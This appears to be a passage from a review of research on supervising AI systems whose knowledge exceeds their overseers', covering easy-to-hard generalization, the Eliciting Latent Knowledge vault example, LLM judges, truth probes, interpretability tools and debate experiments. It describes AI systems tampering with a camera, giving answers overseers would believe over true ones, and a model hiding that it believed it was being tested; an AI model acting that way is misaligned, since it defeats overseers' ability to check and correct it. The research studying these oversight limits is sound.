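A student can also fail on hard problems even after learning a suitable method. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, gave a model the code of a function and an output, and asked for two different inputs that would produce that output. After reinforcement learning, the model solved about 90% of these problems, even for functions it hadn't seen. It usually worked backwards from the output step by step.

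The researchers then made the problems harder. Accuracy stayed above 80% when they asked for three to six inputs instead of two, but fell to 6% when they used functions whose inputs and outputs differ in length. The model had largely stopped working backwards and was guessing whole inputs one after another, often until it ran out of space. It had worked backwards 85% of the time on familiar problems, but did so less than half the time on the three harder sets.

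The remedy was to mix in problems that have only one solution. These rewarded working backwards more consistently than the original training problems did, though they were not clearly harder and were less like the test problems, which asked for several solutions. When trained on equal numbers of both kinds, the model worked backwards almost twice as often on the harder problems and solved many more of them. With a larger share of single-solution problems, it worked backwards even more often, but its accuracy fell because it had less practice at finding several solutions.

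This suggests that developers should choose easy problems by whether they reward a method that will still work on the hard ones, not just by how close they are in difficulty. A student can score 90% with a good method and still have learned it too weakly to use it elsewhere.

### Hard problems that nobody can label

Like PGR, the scores in all these experiments require correct answers, so the hard problems are ones that people or a program can already solve. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to problems such as unsolved scientific questions. They also can't rule out that Llama-2 saw some of the test questions in pretraining, in which case easy examples might have elicited memorised answers. Memorisation is much less likely in *OMEGA* and in Pang and Wang's experiments, where templates or programs generated the problems, and both found sharp limits. The studies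 differ in too many other ways to show how much memorisation matters.

A developer could try to estimate the benefit in advance by setting aside the hardest problems that people can label, training on easier ones, and measuring the gain on the problems set aside. This is worth doing, but it can mislead. In chess, a test on puzzles rated 1500 would often have shown an improvement, even though the same training has no effect or does slight harm on puzzles rated above 2000.

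The estimate is more trustworthy if the unlabelled problems differ from the labelled ones only in degree. That is plausible when each step of a solution occurs in some easy problem, the easy problems also require combining those steps, and the same method remains practical for larger problems. If any of these conditions fails, the student needs a skill that the easy problems didn't require. It may still succeed if it learned that skill in pretraining, but good results on the easy problems are little evidence that it will.

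The shop owner, for instance, might reliably judge small stock-keeping programs used by one person. A larger single-user program mostly poses the same problems on a larger scale, but a program that two people use at once must also handle simultaneous changes, which no single-user program tests. The owner's correct labels are therefore equally consistent with a student that has learned to keep records accurate and one that has learned to write programs that work for one person. Having an expert check a few small two-user programs would help to tell these students apart.

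## What happens when the student knows things its supervisor cannot check?

A student can learn to give the answers its supervisor would believe instead of the true ones, even if every label it trains on is correct. The two kinds of answer differ only where the supervisor would be mistaken, and a careful supervisor doesn't label those cases. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this as a central difficulty in controlling powerful AI. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, means getting a model to report honestly what it knows, including things nobody else can see.

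### The vault and the camera

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of complicated machinery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to run the machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out a planned series of actions. The owner rates some of these predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate the ratings. The system then searches for the actions whose predicted video this model rates highest.

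Some actions keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it but leave the camera showing a picture of it. Both produce the same video and therefore get the same rating. But the predictor could hardly forecast the video correctly unless its calculations somehow took the tampering into account, so it already contains the information the owner needs.

The obvious remedy is to train a reporter, an extra component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The owner labels simple cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is clumsy enough to notice. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would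 believe and gives that as its answer.

Suppose the owner labels 10,000 simple cases correctly. Both reporters match every label, and another 10,000 of the same kind would not separate them. If the owner instead makes 50 predictable mistakes, the human simulator still matches every label but the direct translator matches only 9,950, so the labels favour the human simulator. When the system finds a way of tampering that the owner would miss, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. The human simulator need not aim to deceive the owner, because it fits the labels as well as an honest reporter does.

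The reporter that training produces must therefore depend on something else, such as which one is easier to learn. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training would produce the direct translator, because the predictor already understands the situation. But they want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any method if they can describe a coherent way it could fail.

One such method penalises complicated reporters, on the grounds that the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the translation could be complicated too. If the predictor tracks the world in ever finer detail, translating its calculations into statements about diamonds and thieves may take more and more steps, while the model of the human stays the same size. The human simulator would then eventually be simpler than the reporter that translates.

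Arguments like this show that a failure is possible, not that it is likely. The nearest experimental evidence is from Burns and colleagues. Their student models recovered almost none of the gap when each question included the weak supervisor's label. But many of those labels were wrong, so training rewarded the students for simulating their supervisor. In the vault example, all the labels are right, which is a harder case.

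### Does checking take less knowledge than solving?

Supervisors can sometimes check answers they could not have found themselves, and the problem would be much smaller if they usually could. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 do.

Other answers are harder to check without knowing the subject. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) includes a test question about a company that leases telephones for two years from April 2023. It pays $3,000 at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each year of the lease. Its expense for 2023 is $7,875, because the accounting rule spreads the total of $21,000 evenly over 24 months, nine of which fall in 2023. Someone who doesn't know the rule can check this arithmetic but can't tell whether the expense is $7,875 or the tempting answer of $3,000,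 which is what the company paid that year.

Krumdick and colleagues collected 200 questions, most of them about business and finance, and had six language models answer each one. Analysts with finance degrees marked the answers with a correct solution to refer to. Five of the models then acted as judges. The researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the judges agreed with the analysts. Kappa corrects for chance in the same way as the CAPA score, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

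The table shows GPT-4o's results when it had to pick the better of two answers, exactly one of which was correct. It separates the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly itself from those it had got wrong.

| Answer key GPT-4o received | Kappa where it had been right | Kappa where it had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Its own answer | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| A correct answer written by a person | 0.86 | 0.80 |

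GPT-4o was much worse at judging answers to questions it could not answer itself. When given a correct answer to compare against, it judged them almost as well as the others, so the gap came mostly from not knowing the answer rather than from those questions being harder to mark. When it used its own wrong answer for comparison, its accuracy was close to chance.

Being able to answer a question doesn't guarantee that a model can judge answers to it either. Without a key, the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B had a kappa of 0.12 on the pairs whose questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the rest. A correct key helped it a great deal. With human-written keys, Qwen agreed with the analysts more than GPT-4o did with its own answers as keys when marking single answers (0.63 to 0.52), but less when comparing pairs (0.56 to 0.64).

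However, a wrong answer key can be worse than none. In one comparison, agreement (kappa) was 0.46 with no key and 0.21 with a wrong one. Of the 40 questions Krumdick and colleagues took from MT-Bench, a popular benchmark, 15 had model-written reference answers that were wrong or inconsistent.

A developer who has only a few correct labels could use them to measure a judge's biases and correct for those biases on the unlabeled questions. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2025) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of correct labels needed by more than half.

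### Better students make less obvious mistakes

The quality of a check also depends on which model wrote the solution. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models both solve and check about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. The checker received a problem and a proposed solution but no answer key, and reasoned in writing before giving its verdict.

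On harder problems, the checker models rejected more of the correct solutions, but they showed no consistent change in how many wrong ones they caught. Checkers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results, so checking takes as much knowledge as solving. On hard problems, their own attempt is more likely to be wrong, and 39.1% of mistaken rejections in the hard group came with an error of this kind in the checker's reasoning.

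The share of wrong solutions that the checkers caught depended mainly on the solver's strength. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the difference is not explained simply by strong solvers failing on harder problems. Weak solvers often contradicted themselves or made other visible slips, whereas strong ones were more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. The two Qwen models might also share blind spots, but nearly all the checkers caught a smaller share of the stronger solvers' wrong solutions.

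A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose a weak solver gets 40 of 100 problems right, and a checker accepts 85% of its correct solutions and rejects 68% of its wrong ones. The checker accepts 34 correct solutions and about 19 wrong ones, so the share that is correct rises from 40% to 64%. Suppose a strong solver gets 80 right, and the checker accepts 95% of its correct solutions but rejects only 17% of its wrong ones. The checker accepts 76 correct solutions and about 17 wrong ones, so the share that is correct rises only from 80% to 82%.

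Stronger checkers helped mostly on problems of medium difficulty, where checking accuracy rose almost in proportion to the checker's ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at around 65%, where guessing would give 50%. On hard verbal reasoning problems, stronger checkers did no better than weaker ones. When the solver was strong, filtering its solutions with GPT-4o was barely more useful than filtering them with Qwen2.5-7B.

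Current models would no doubt check many of these problems far better. But how well they check will probably still depend on the solver, because a better solver stops making the obvious mistakes. A supervisor who objects less often as a student improves therefore can't tell how much of the change comes from fewer mistakes and how much from subtler ones.

### Looking for the answer inside the model

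If nobody can check the student's answers, researchers can still look for what it knows in its activations, the numbers it computes internally. They often use a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes these activations as input. Training a probe normally requires correct labels, but contrast-consistent search (CCS), a 2022 method by Burns, Ye and colleagues, does not need them.

CCS makes two copies of each claim and adds "Yes" to one and "No" to the other. The probe gives the copies probabilities of being true, $p_+$ and $p_-$, and training minimises

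$$\left(p_+ - (1 - p_-)\right)^2 + \min(p_+, p_-)^2$$

The squared bracket is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one copy is true. The other term stops the probe from always outputting 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

This loss rewards consistency and confidence but does not directly reward truth. If the prompt mentions a character's opinion, a probe that detects whether the character agrees with each copy can also be consistent and confident. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that CCS can find such a probe.

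Probes that learn from correct labels have looked more promising. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Linear probes could usually still recover the right answer from the model's activations, especially in its middle layers. So a model can represent a correct answer while giving a wrong one. But the researchers had trained the model to make these errors and had correct labels for training the probes.

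In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens under less convenient conditions. They assumed that a developer has unlabelled examples of a hard task, correct labels for a much easier one, and a pretrained model. They used Llama 3.1 with 8 or 70 billion parameters. Unsupervised elicitation uses only the unlabelled examples, and easy-to-hard methods use only the labels for the easier task.

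Some of their methods prompted the model to judge each claim, either directly or after showing it examples it had labelled itself in earlier rounds. Others trained probes, including CCS. Another probe used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which the differences between the "Yes" and "No" copies vary most. An easy-to-hard probe learned from statements about which of two numbers is larger.

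The researchers also tried two new methods. The first trained a single probe on the CCS loss and the easy labels together. The second combined up to 256 probes, weighting each by how well it agreed with the others or how well it did on the easy task. For comparison, they gave some prompts and probes the correct labels for the hard task.

### When another pattern is easier to find than the truth

The first test concerned patterns more salient than truth. The model had to identify the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem. When the prompt added that a professor favoured one solution, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Changing the punctuation of one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually lowered it by less than 2.

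The results were worse with political statements from a fact-checking website. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the methods' answers mostly matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. Only the combinations of PCA probes avoided this. With comments from a news site, nearly all the methods detected toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness.

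Canavan and colleagues suggest that political leaning, toxicity and a professor's opinion are more salient to the model than the properties it was asked about. That is plausible, but they too infer salience only from the results.

### Rare attacks and questions without answers

Real data is often lopsided. A developer looking for malicious code, for instance, may have thousands of harmless examples and hardly any attacks. This is a particular problem for CCS, which tries to remove the effect of the added word by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" copy and the average "No" activation from each "No" copy. If every training claim is true, every "Yes" copy is true and every "No" copy is false, so the subtraction should also remove information about truth.

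To test this, Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. They measured performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen malicious sequence gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two malicious sequences have suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three safe ones have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The malicious sequence scores higher in five of the six malicious-safe pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

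When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe, which never used those sequences, exceeded 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the larger Llama model, even though it had learned only from comparisons of numbers. With the smaller model it reached only 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 when half of the training sequences were malicious.

Imbalanced training data was not always harmful. On the mathematics problems, CCS and PCA probes trained only on correct solutions did much worse than those trained on balanced data, as the researchers expected. The researchers expected trouble for the same reason when the probes were trained only on incorrect solutions, but those probes did at least as well as with balanced data.

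The last test mixed mathematics with political claims that have no objective answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give such claims scores near the middle and keep its extreme scores for mathematics. Canavan and colleagues measured this with what they call relative confidence, which compares how much the scores vary within mathematics with how much they vary overall:

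$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(\text{mathematics})}{\text{Var}(\text{equal mix of both})}$$

If the average score is the same for both kinds of claim, but the variance is 9 for mathematics and 1 for politics, the overall variance is 5 and the relative confidence is 4.5/5 = 0.9. If the scores are distributed identically, the relative confidence is 0.5. Every method that lacked the correct labels scored below 0.6, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. A developer who trusted only the most confident verdicts would therefore have accepted many verdicts on questions with no right answer. CCS also scored poorly, but because it mostly separated mathematics from politics.

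Combining probes, or combining unlabelled data with easy labels, sometimes helped, but neither approach worked reliably on all three tests. The results may slightly overstate how well the methods work, since the researchers used correct labels to decide which end of an unsupervised probe's scale meant "true". On the other hand, they tested no method that fine-tunes the model, and the model had to answer without reasoning in writing first. Mixing mathematics with politics is also somewhat artificial. The tests show that success on standard datasets is poor evidence of success elsewhere, but they don't show how often real tasks will have these problems.

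### Could better tools replace the missing check?

Better tools for reading a model's internals might do what these probes could not. If a tool could reveal that the predictor has registered the camera tampering, the owner would not need to spot it on the video. But the reporter in the vault example already reads the predictor's internals, and the difficulty is training it to translate them honestly. Any tool that turns activations into statements has the same difficulty.

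*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train such a tool without human judgements. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Without human labels, training doesn't directly push the tool towards what a person would believe.

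In Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, this tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it. Other methods supported these findings. The tool also helped AI agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. It wouldn't penalize a false detail that didn't make the reconstruction worse, so a developer still needs some independent way to check the descriptions.

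Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a model's writing may reveal less of what it knows. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how neural networks work, but now focuses more on research that could help with safety within 18 months. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. For now, a supervisor can use a student's internals to decide where to look more closely, but not to certify an answer that nobody can check.

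### A missing fact, skill or concept

How well any remedy works probably depends on what the supervisor is missing. It may lack a fact, as when the vault's owner knows what a theft is but can't see that the camera shows a false picture. The evidence is strongest for this kind of gap, and fairly encouraging. When Krumdick and colleagues gave GPT-4o the missing answer, its judgement recovered almost completely. Debate experiments study the same problem by letting only the debaters see a text. But these remedies need someone who has the fact. Christiano and colleagues consider asking a trusted person to tamper with the vault secretly and then label the results. This would penalise a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates an observer who thinks of every trick a person could devise, and that reporter would still miss a trick that no person could think of.

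The shop owner understands what it means for a program to lose records but lacks the skill to read the code and find out whether it will. Zhou and colleagues' hard problems mostly test this case, and the results are discouraging when the checker has no help. Krumdick and colleagues' finance questions combine the two cases, because their answer keys give both the accounting rule and the result of applying it. AI assistance might make up for a missing skill, but Christiano and colleagues point out that it could require a lot of computation. For instance, training a model to explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more computation than training one to predict the shape.

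A missing concept is harder to make up for. Suppose the system tampers with the camera by exploiting a property of transistors that follows from undiscovered physics. Neither knowing which transistor is involved nor practising camera inspection would help the owner. The owner could try to adopt the system's way of describing the world, but that description might not contain anything recognisable as a diamond or a room. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch.

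Some mismatches are easy to resolve. For example, if the system records what is at every point in space, a simple rule is enough to determine whether the diamond is inside the vault. Christiano and colleagues worry more about messy internal descriptions that have no short translation. The owner might then be able to predict the video very well and still not know how to label it.

The reasons to expect trouble when a supervisor lacks a concept come mainly from argument and simplified theory, such as Oliveira and Paquette's result that a student without pretraining can't recover what its supervisor can't represent. The experiments on judges and probes don't isolate this case, because people understand all the questions and know the right answer where there is one. Ordinary weak-to-strong experiments may include it by accident, since a small model probably lacks some of the concepts a large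 one has. A direct test would first have to establish that the small model lacks a particular concept and that the large one has it. If people also understand the concept, they could then check whether the large model still uses it after training on the small model's labels.

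## Can non-experts with help judge expert-level work?

A supervisor who lacks a fact or a skill might be able to rely on an AI system for it, even one that isn't fully trustworthy. The shop owner could question the model about its code, for example, or ask a second model to look for faults in it. These are forms of scalable oversight. They are hard to test because someone has to know whether the owner judged the code correctly.

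### Sandwiching

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed sandwiching as a way to practise on existing models. Non-experts work with a model more capable than they are, and experts check what they get out of it. The name refers to the model's ability, which must lie between that of the two groups. In one of Cotra's examples, expert programmers train a model to write short functions, and people who can't code then try to match the result without the programmers' help. In another, people fluent in English or French who barely know the other language have to train a model to translate between the two.

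In Bowman and colleagues' version, the non-experts adjust the model, or how they use it, until they are satisfied. The experts then compare its work with that of a model trained under expert supervision. If the non-experts were satisfied too soon, the researchers revise the method and start again. The researchers eventually want a method that non-experts can rely on the first time they use it, because nobody will be able to correct them once models outperform every expert.

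The test works only if the experts know better than the model. Otherwise they would miss some of the same mistakes as the non-experts, and a method that failed could appear to have worked. This requirement is also the main limitation of sandwiching. The test shows whether a method can make up for the difference between non-experts and experts, but a superhuman model may differ from the best experts in other ways.

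### People with an assistant

Bowman and colleagues tried the simplest method, letting people chat with the model. Their assistant had 52 billion parameters and often made mistakes. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers school, university and professional subjects. The other group answered questions from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset, about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

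| | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, or readers with unlimited time (estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model clearly did better than either unaided people or the model alone, but worse than the experts. The experiment had only five participants in each group, and Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each group who had scored higher unaided than the model's best result. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked, an advantage that supervisors of a superhuman model won't have.

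The improvement doesn't show that people could tell when the model was wrong. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions with four options each and guesses the rest, for a score of about 55. The model gets 57% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person answers the 40 and accepts the model's answers to the other 60 without checking them, the score is 40 + 0.57 × 60, or about 74. These figures are made up, but they are close to the real ones for exam questions.

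Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found some evidence of this strategy. On exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. A second dataset showed the same pattern. Participants may simply have asked more about harder questions, so this doesn't prove that questioning the model was useless. The stories showed no such pattern, perhaps because participants could search the text for whatever the model quoted. But if people mostly succeed by combining what they know with what the model knows, they will contribute less as models come to know nearly everything their supervisors do.

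Participants were also confidently wrong at times. When their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on exam questions and 88% on stories. One participant had to identify which leadership style had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment. The participant asked the model about each style in a separate conversation, a method others had found useful. The model ranked democratic leadership first in one conversation and rejected authoritarian leadership in the next, so the participant chose democratic, but the correct answer was authoritarian. Cross-examination can expose contradictions, but it offers little protection when a model makes the same mistake consistently.

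### Hearing both sides

In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, which would make telling the truth a debater's best strategy.

The first tests with people were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), writers read a story from the QuALITY dataset and argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, with short excerpts as evidence. Judges then had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers. They did best when they saw the excerpts without the arguments, and worst when they had only the story.

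In an earlier experiment, the opposing arguments had not addressed each other, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes for each verdict. Judges were right 74.8% of the time when they saw only the excerpts and the story, and 72.2% when they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that could easily be chance. The arguments still didn't help when the researchers changed the incentives so that judges abstained unless they were fairly sure.

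In later experiments, the judge could not read the story. In the first, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), most participants were members of a university debating team. The debaters read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and some short quotations from it, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, judges also questioned a single consultant, who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

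*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment in which language models debated and both people and models judged. For the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model without access to the story picked the most persuasive. The table shows the percentage of questions that judges answered correctly.

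| Experiment | Debaters or consultant | Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84 | 74 |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78 | 80 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88 | 78 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language models | 76 | 54 |

Without debate or a consultant, human judges in the second experiment scored 60% and model judges scored 48%. Debate brought the human judges close to the 89% or more that Khan and colleagues would expect from someone who had read the story.

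GPT-4 may have failed as a debater in the first experiment because it argued badly. It quoted less than half as much as people did, often repeated itself and was easy to catch when it had to lie. Skilled human consultants were much better liars and fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge never got the key evidence from a dishonest consultant, whereas in a debate the other side would have had a reason to supply it.

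Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. This was because extra persuasive skill helped the debater with the right answer more than their opponent, while it mainly made consultants better at defending wrong answers.

Training models to debate seems to help further. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compared trained debaters with pairs of consultants, each trained to persuade the judge of its own answer. Judges were more accurate with the debaters, even when they saw just one speech from each side and the two formats were identical. The debaters had presumably learned to make arguments that would hold up against an opponent.

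### What a quotation can settle

The successful story debates depended on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which its answer is right, and the judge would have no way to tell. When the quotations are verified, the judge only has to read a few lines and decide whether they support the claim, which most people can do. The human debates revealed 3.5% of the story on average, so judges didn't need to see much of the evidence if the debaters chose it well.

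A quotation proves only that the words are in the text. One question in the counter-argument experiment asked about the main concern of an alien ship with people on board. The right answer was delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writers defending the two answers quoted the same line, in which the ship's machine worries that its masters will be displeased. The honest writer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but no quotation could prove that. In a live debate, the judge could ask the other side for a line that mentions them and treat a failure to produce one as evidence.

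Debate only works if both sides know the text well and the judge is patient. In 46% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In a third of them, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or right after changing their mind. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round in both situations.

Many expert questions can't be settled by a single text. Khan and colleagues suggest that debaters could point to experimental data in physics or use simulators in mathematics. But a model may have learned facts in training that it can't trace to any source. A judge then has to rely on whether the other debater objects, which is weak evidence if that debater hasn't learned those facts either.

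### When the judge can already see everything

In the story debates, judges lacked information but could reason about it well once they had it. Debate has usually helped less when judges lack skill, meaning that they can see the whole problem and still can't solve it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weak language models judge stronger ones on tasks that included mathematics, coding, logic and problems with images. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), debate's gains over consultancy were weak or absent when the judge could see all the information.

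Debaters can supply a missing fact by quoting it, but they can't as easily teach the judge a missing skill. If two models debate whether line 212 locks the database correctly, showing the shop owner line 212 won't help. The owner would need to understand databases to know which argument is better, and is likely to be swayed by whichever sounds more convincing. Debaters might also hide a mistake in an argument too long and complicated for anyone to find it.

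A critic can sometimes get around this by turning the dispute into something the judge can observe. It could tell the owner to open the program on two computers, save an order on each at the same moment, and count how many orders are stored. The owner needs no knowledge of databases to see that one is missing. This works better for exposing faults than for ruling them out. If the critic finds nothing, the owner has to trust that it is competent and really looked before concluding that the program works.

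Elasky and colleagues' results fit this account. They tested recent models on 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. One model proposed and defended a solution, and the same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with it. Neither role required the model to argue for an answer it judged wrong. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct, using the problem and everything the proposer and critic had written. In the comparison without a critic, the proposer still defended its solution.

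They scored the judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for approving everything. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", let $TP$ be the number of times the judge gave that verdict rightly, $FP$ the number of times it gave it wrongly, and $FN$ the number of times it should have given it but didn't. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

and macro-F1 is the average over the two verdicts. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves them all, its accuracy is 70%. Its $F_1$ is 140/170 = 0.82 for "correct" but 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

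The table shows how much the critic changed macro-F1, in percentage points.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

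Debate can therefore help a judge that lacks skill, sometimes a great deal. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the puzzles on its own, compared with 62.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the first result in the table depended on how the prompts were worded, and fell to 7.3 points with simpler prompts.

In the three pairings where the critic helped, it was much better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, within the margin of error. The judge also checked the work less often once a critic was involved, and summarised the critic's objection instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, especially because the critic's advantage and the judge's testing always occurred together.

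Judges improved mainly by rejecting more wrong solutions. In the successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions they approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions they rejected hardly changed. Critics gave judges something definite to check, such as an input on which the program fails. Nearly all of the gain came from the first critique, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

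The judges here were models, and people may check a critic's claims less diligently. Earlier studies that Elasky and colleagues cite did find that model-written critiques help people notice flaws in summaries and code. But the critics also reported problems that didn't exist, and although larger models were better critics, their own work was harder to criticise.

### Seeing the model's answer first

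The consultants in the story debates were wrong half the time, so a judge who always believed them would have scored 50%. A real assistant is usually right, so believing it is a much better strategy and harder to improve on. Recchia and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that they knew of no published experiment in which any oversight method had helped human judges do better than they would by consulting a modern frontier model that chooses its own answer.

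The researchers ran two experiments of their own, with two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. They chose the questions so that the model would be right on three out of four, and told participants that it was right most of the time but not always.

In the first experiment, 192 people gave an initial guess, chatted with GPT-3.5 and answered again. Half of them first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after the conversation, but the model alone scored 75%. People who had read the arguments scored 73% and the rest 69%, a difference that was not statistically significant, but the readers moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when the model was wrong. Offering a bonus for good questioning strategies made no clear difference.

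The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions. They saw GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half also received a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. Those with the lists scored 73%, and those without scored 74%. The poor quality of the lists partly explains this result, since experts considered only about 40% of the questions on them likely to be useful.

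Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and trust evidence that supports what one already believes. An explanation of a legal rule may contain five true statements and one false one. Someone who looks up the true ones will find them confirmed and may then trust the conclusion too. A second wave of the experiment paid participants $15 for each correct answer, but the effect remained.

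Ten other people answered the same questions with online research but no AI, and scored 73%. Their individual scores varied much more than those of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Two got 88% and 90%, higher than anyone in the GPT-4 group, while two others got only 50% and 58%. Anyone who always followed GPT-4 would have scored 75%, so seeing its answers may have helped people who were weak at research and held back those who were strong. But the group without AI was very small, and the study didn't assign people to it at random.

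The experiment also didn't vary when people saw the answer, so we can't tell from it whether seeing the answer later would have helped. Bowman and colleagues cite some evidence that it might. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, people working with an AI system did worse if they saw its answer and explanation before trying the problem themselves. Delaying the answer is easy, but a supervisor who can guess what the model would say may be biased anyway.

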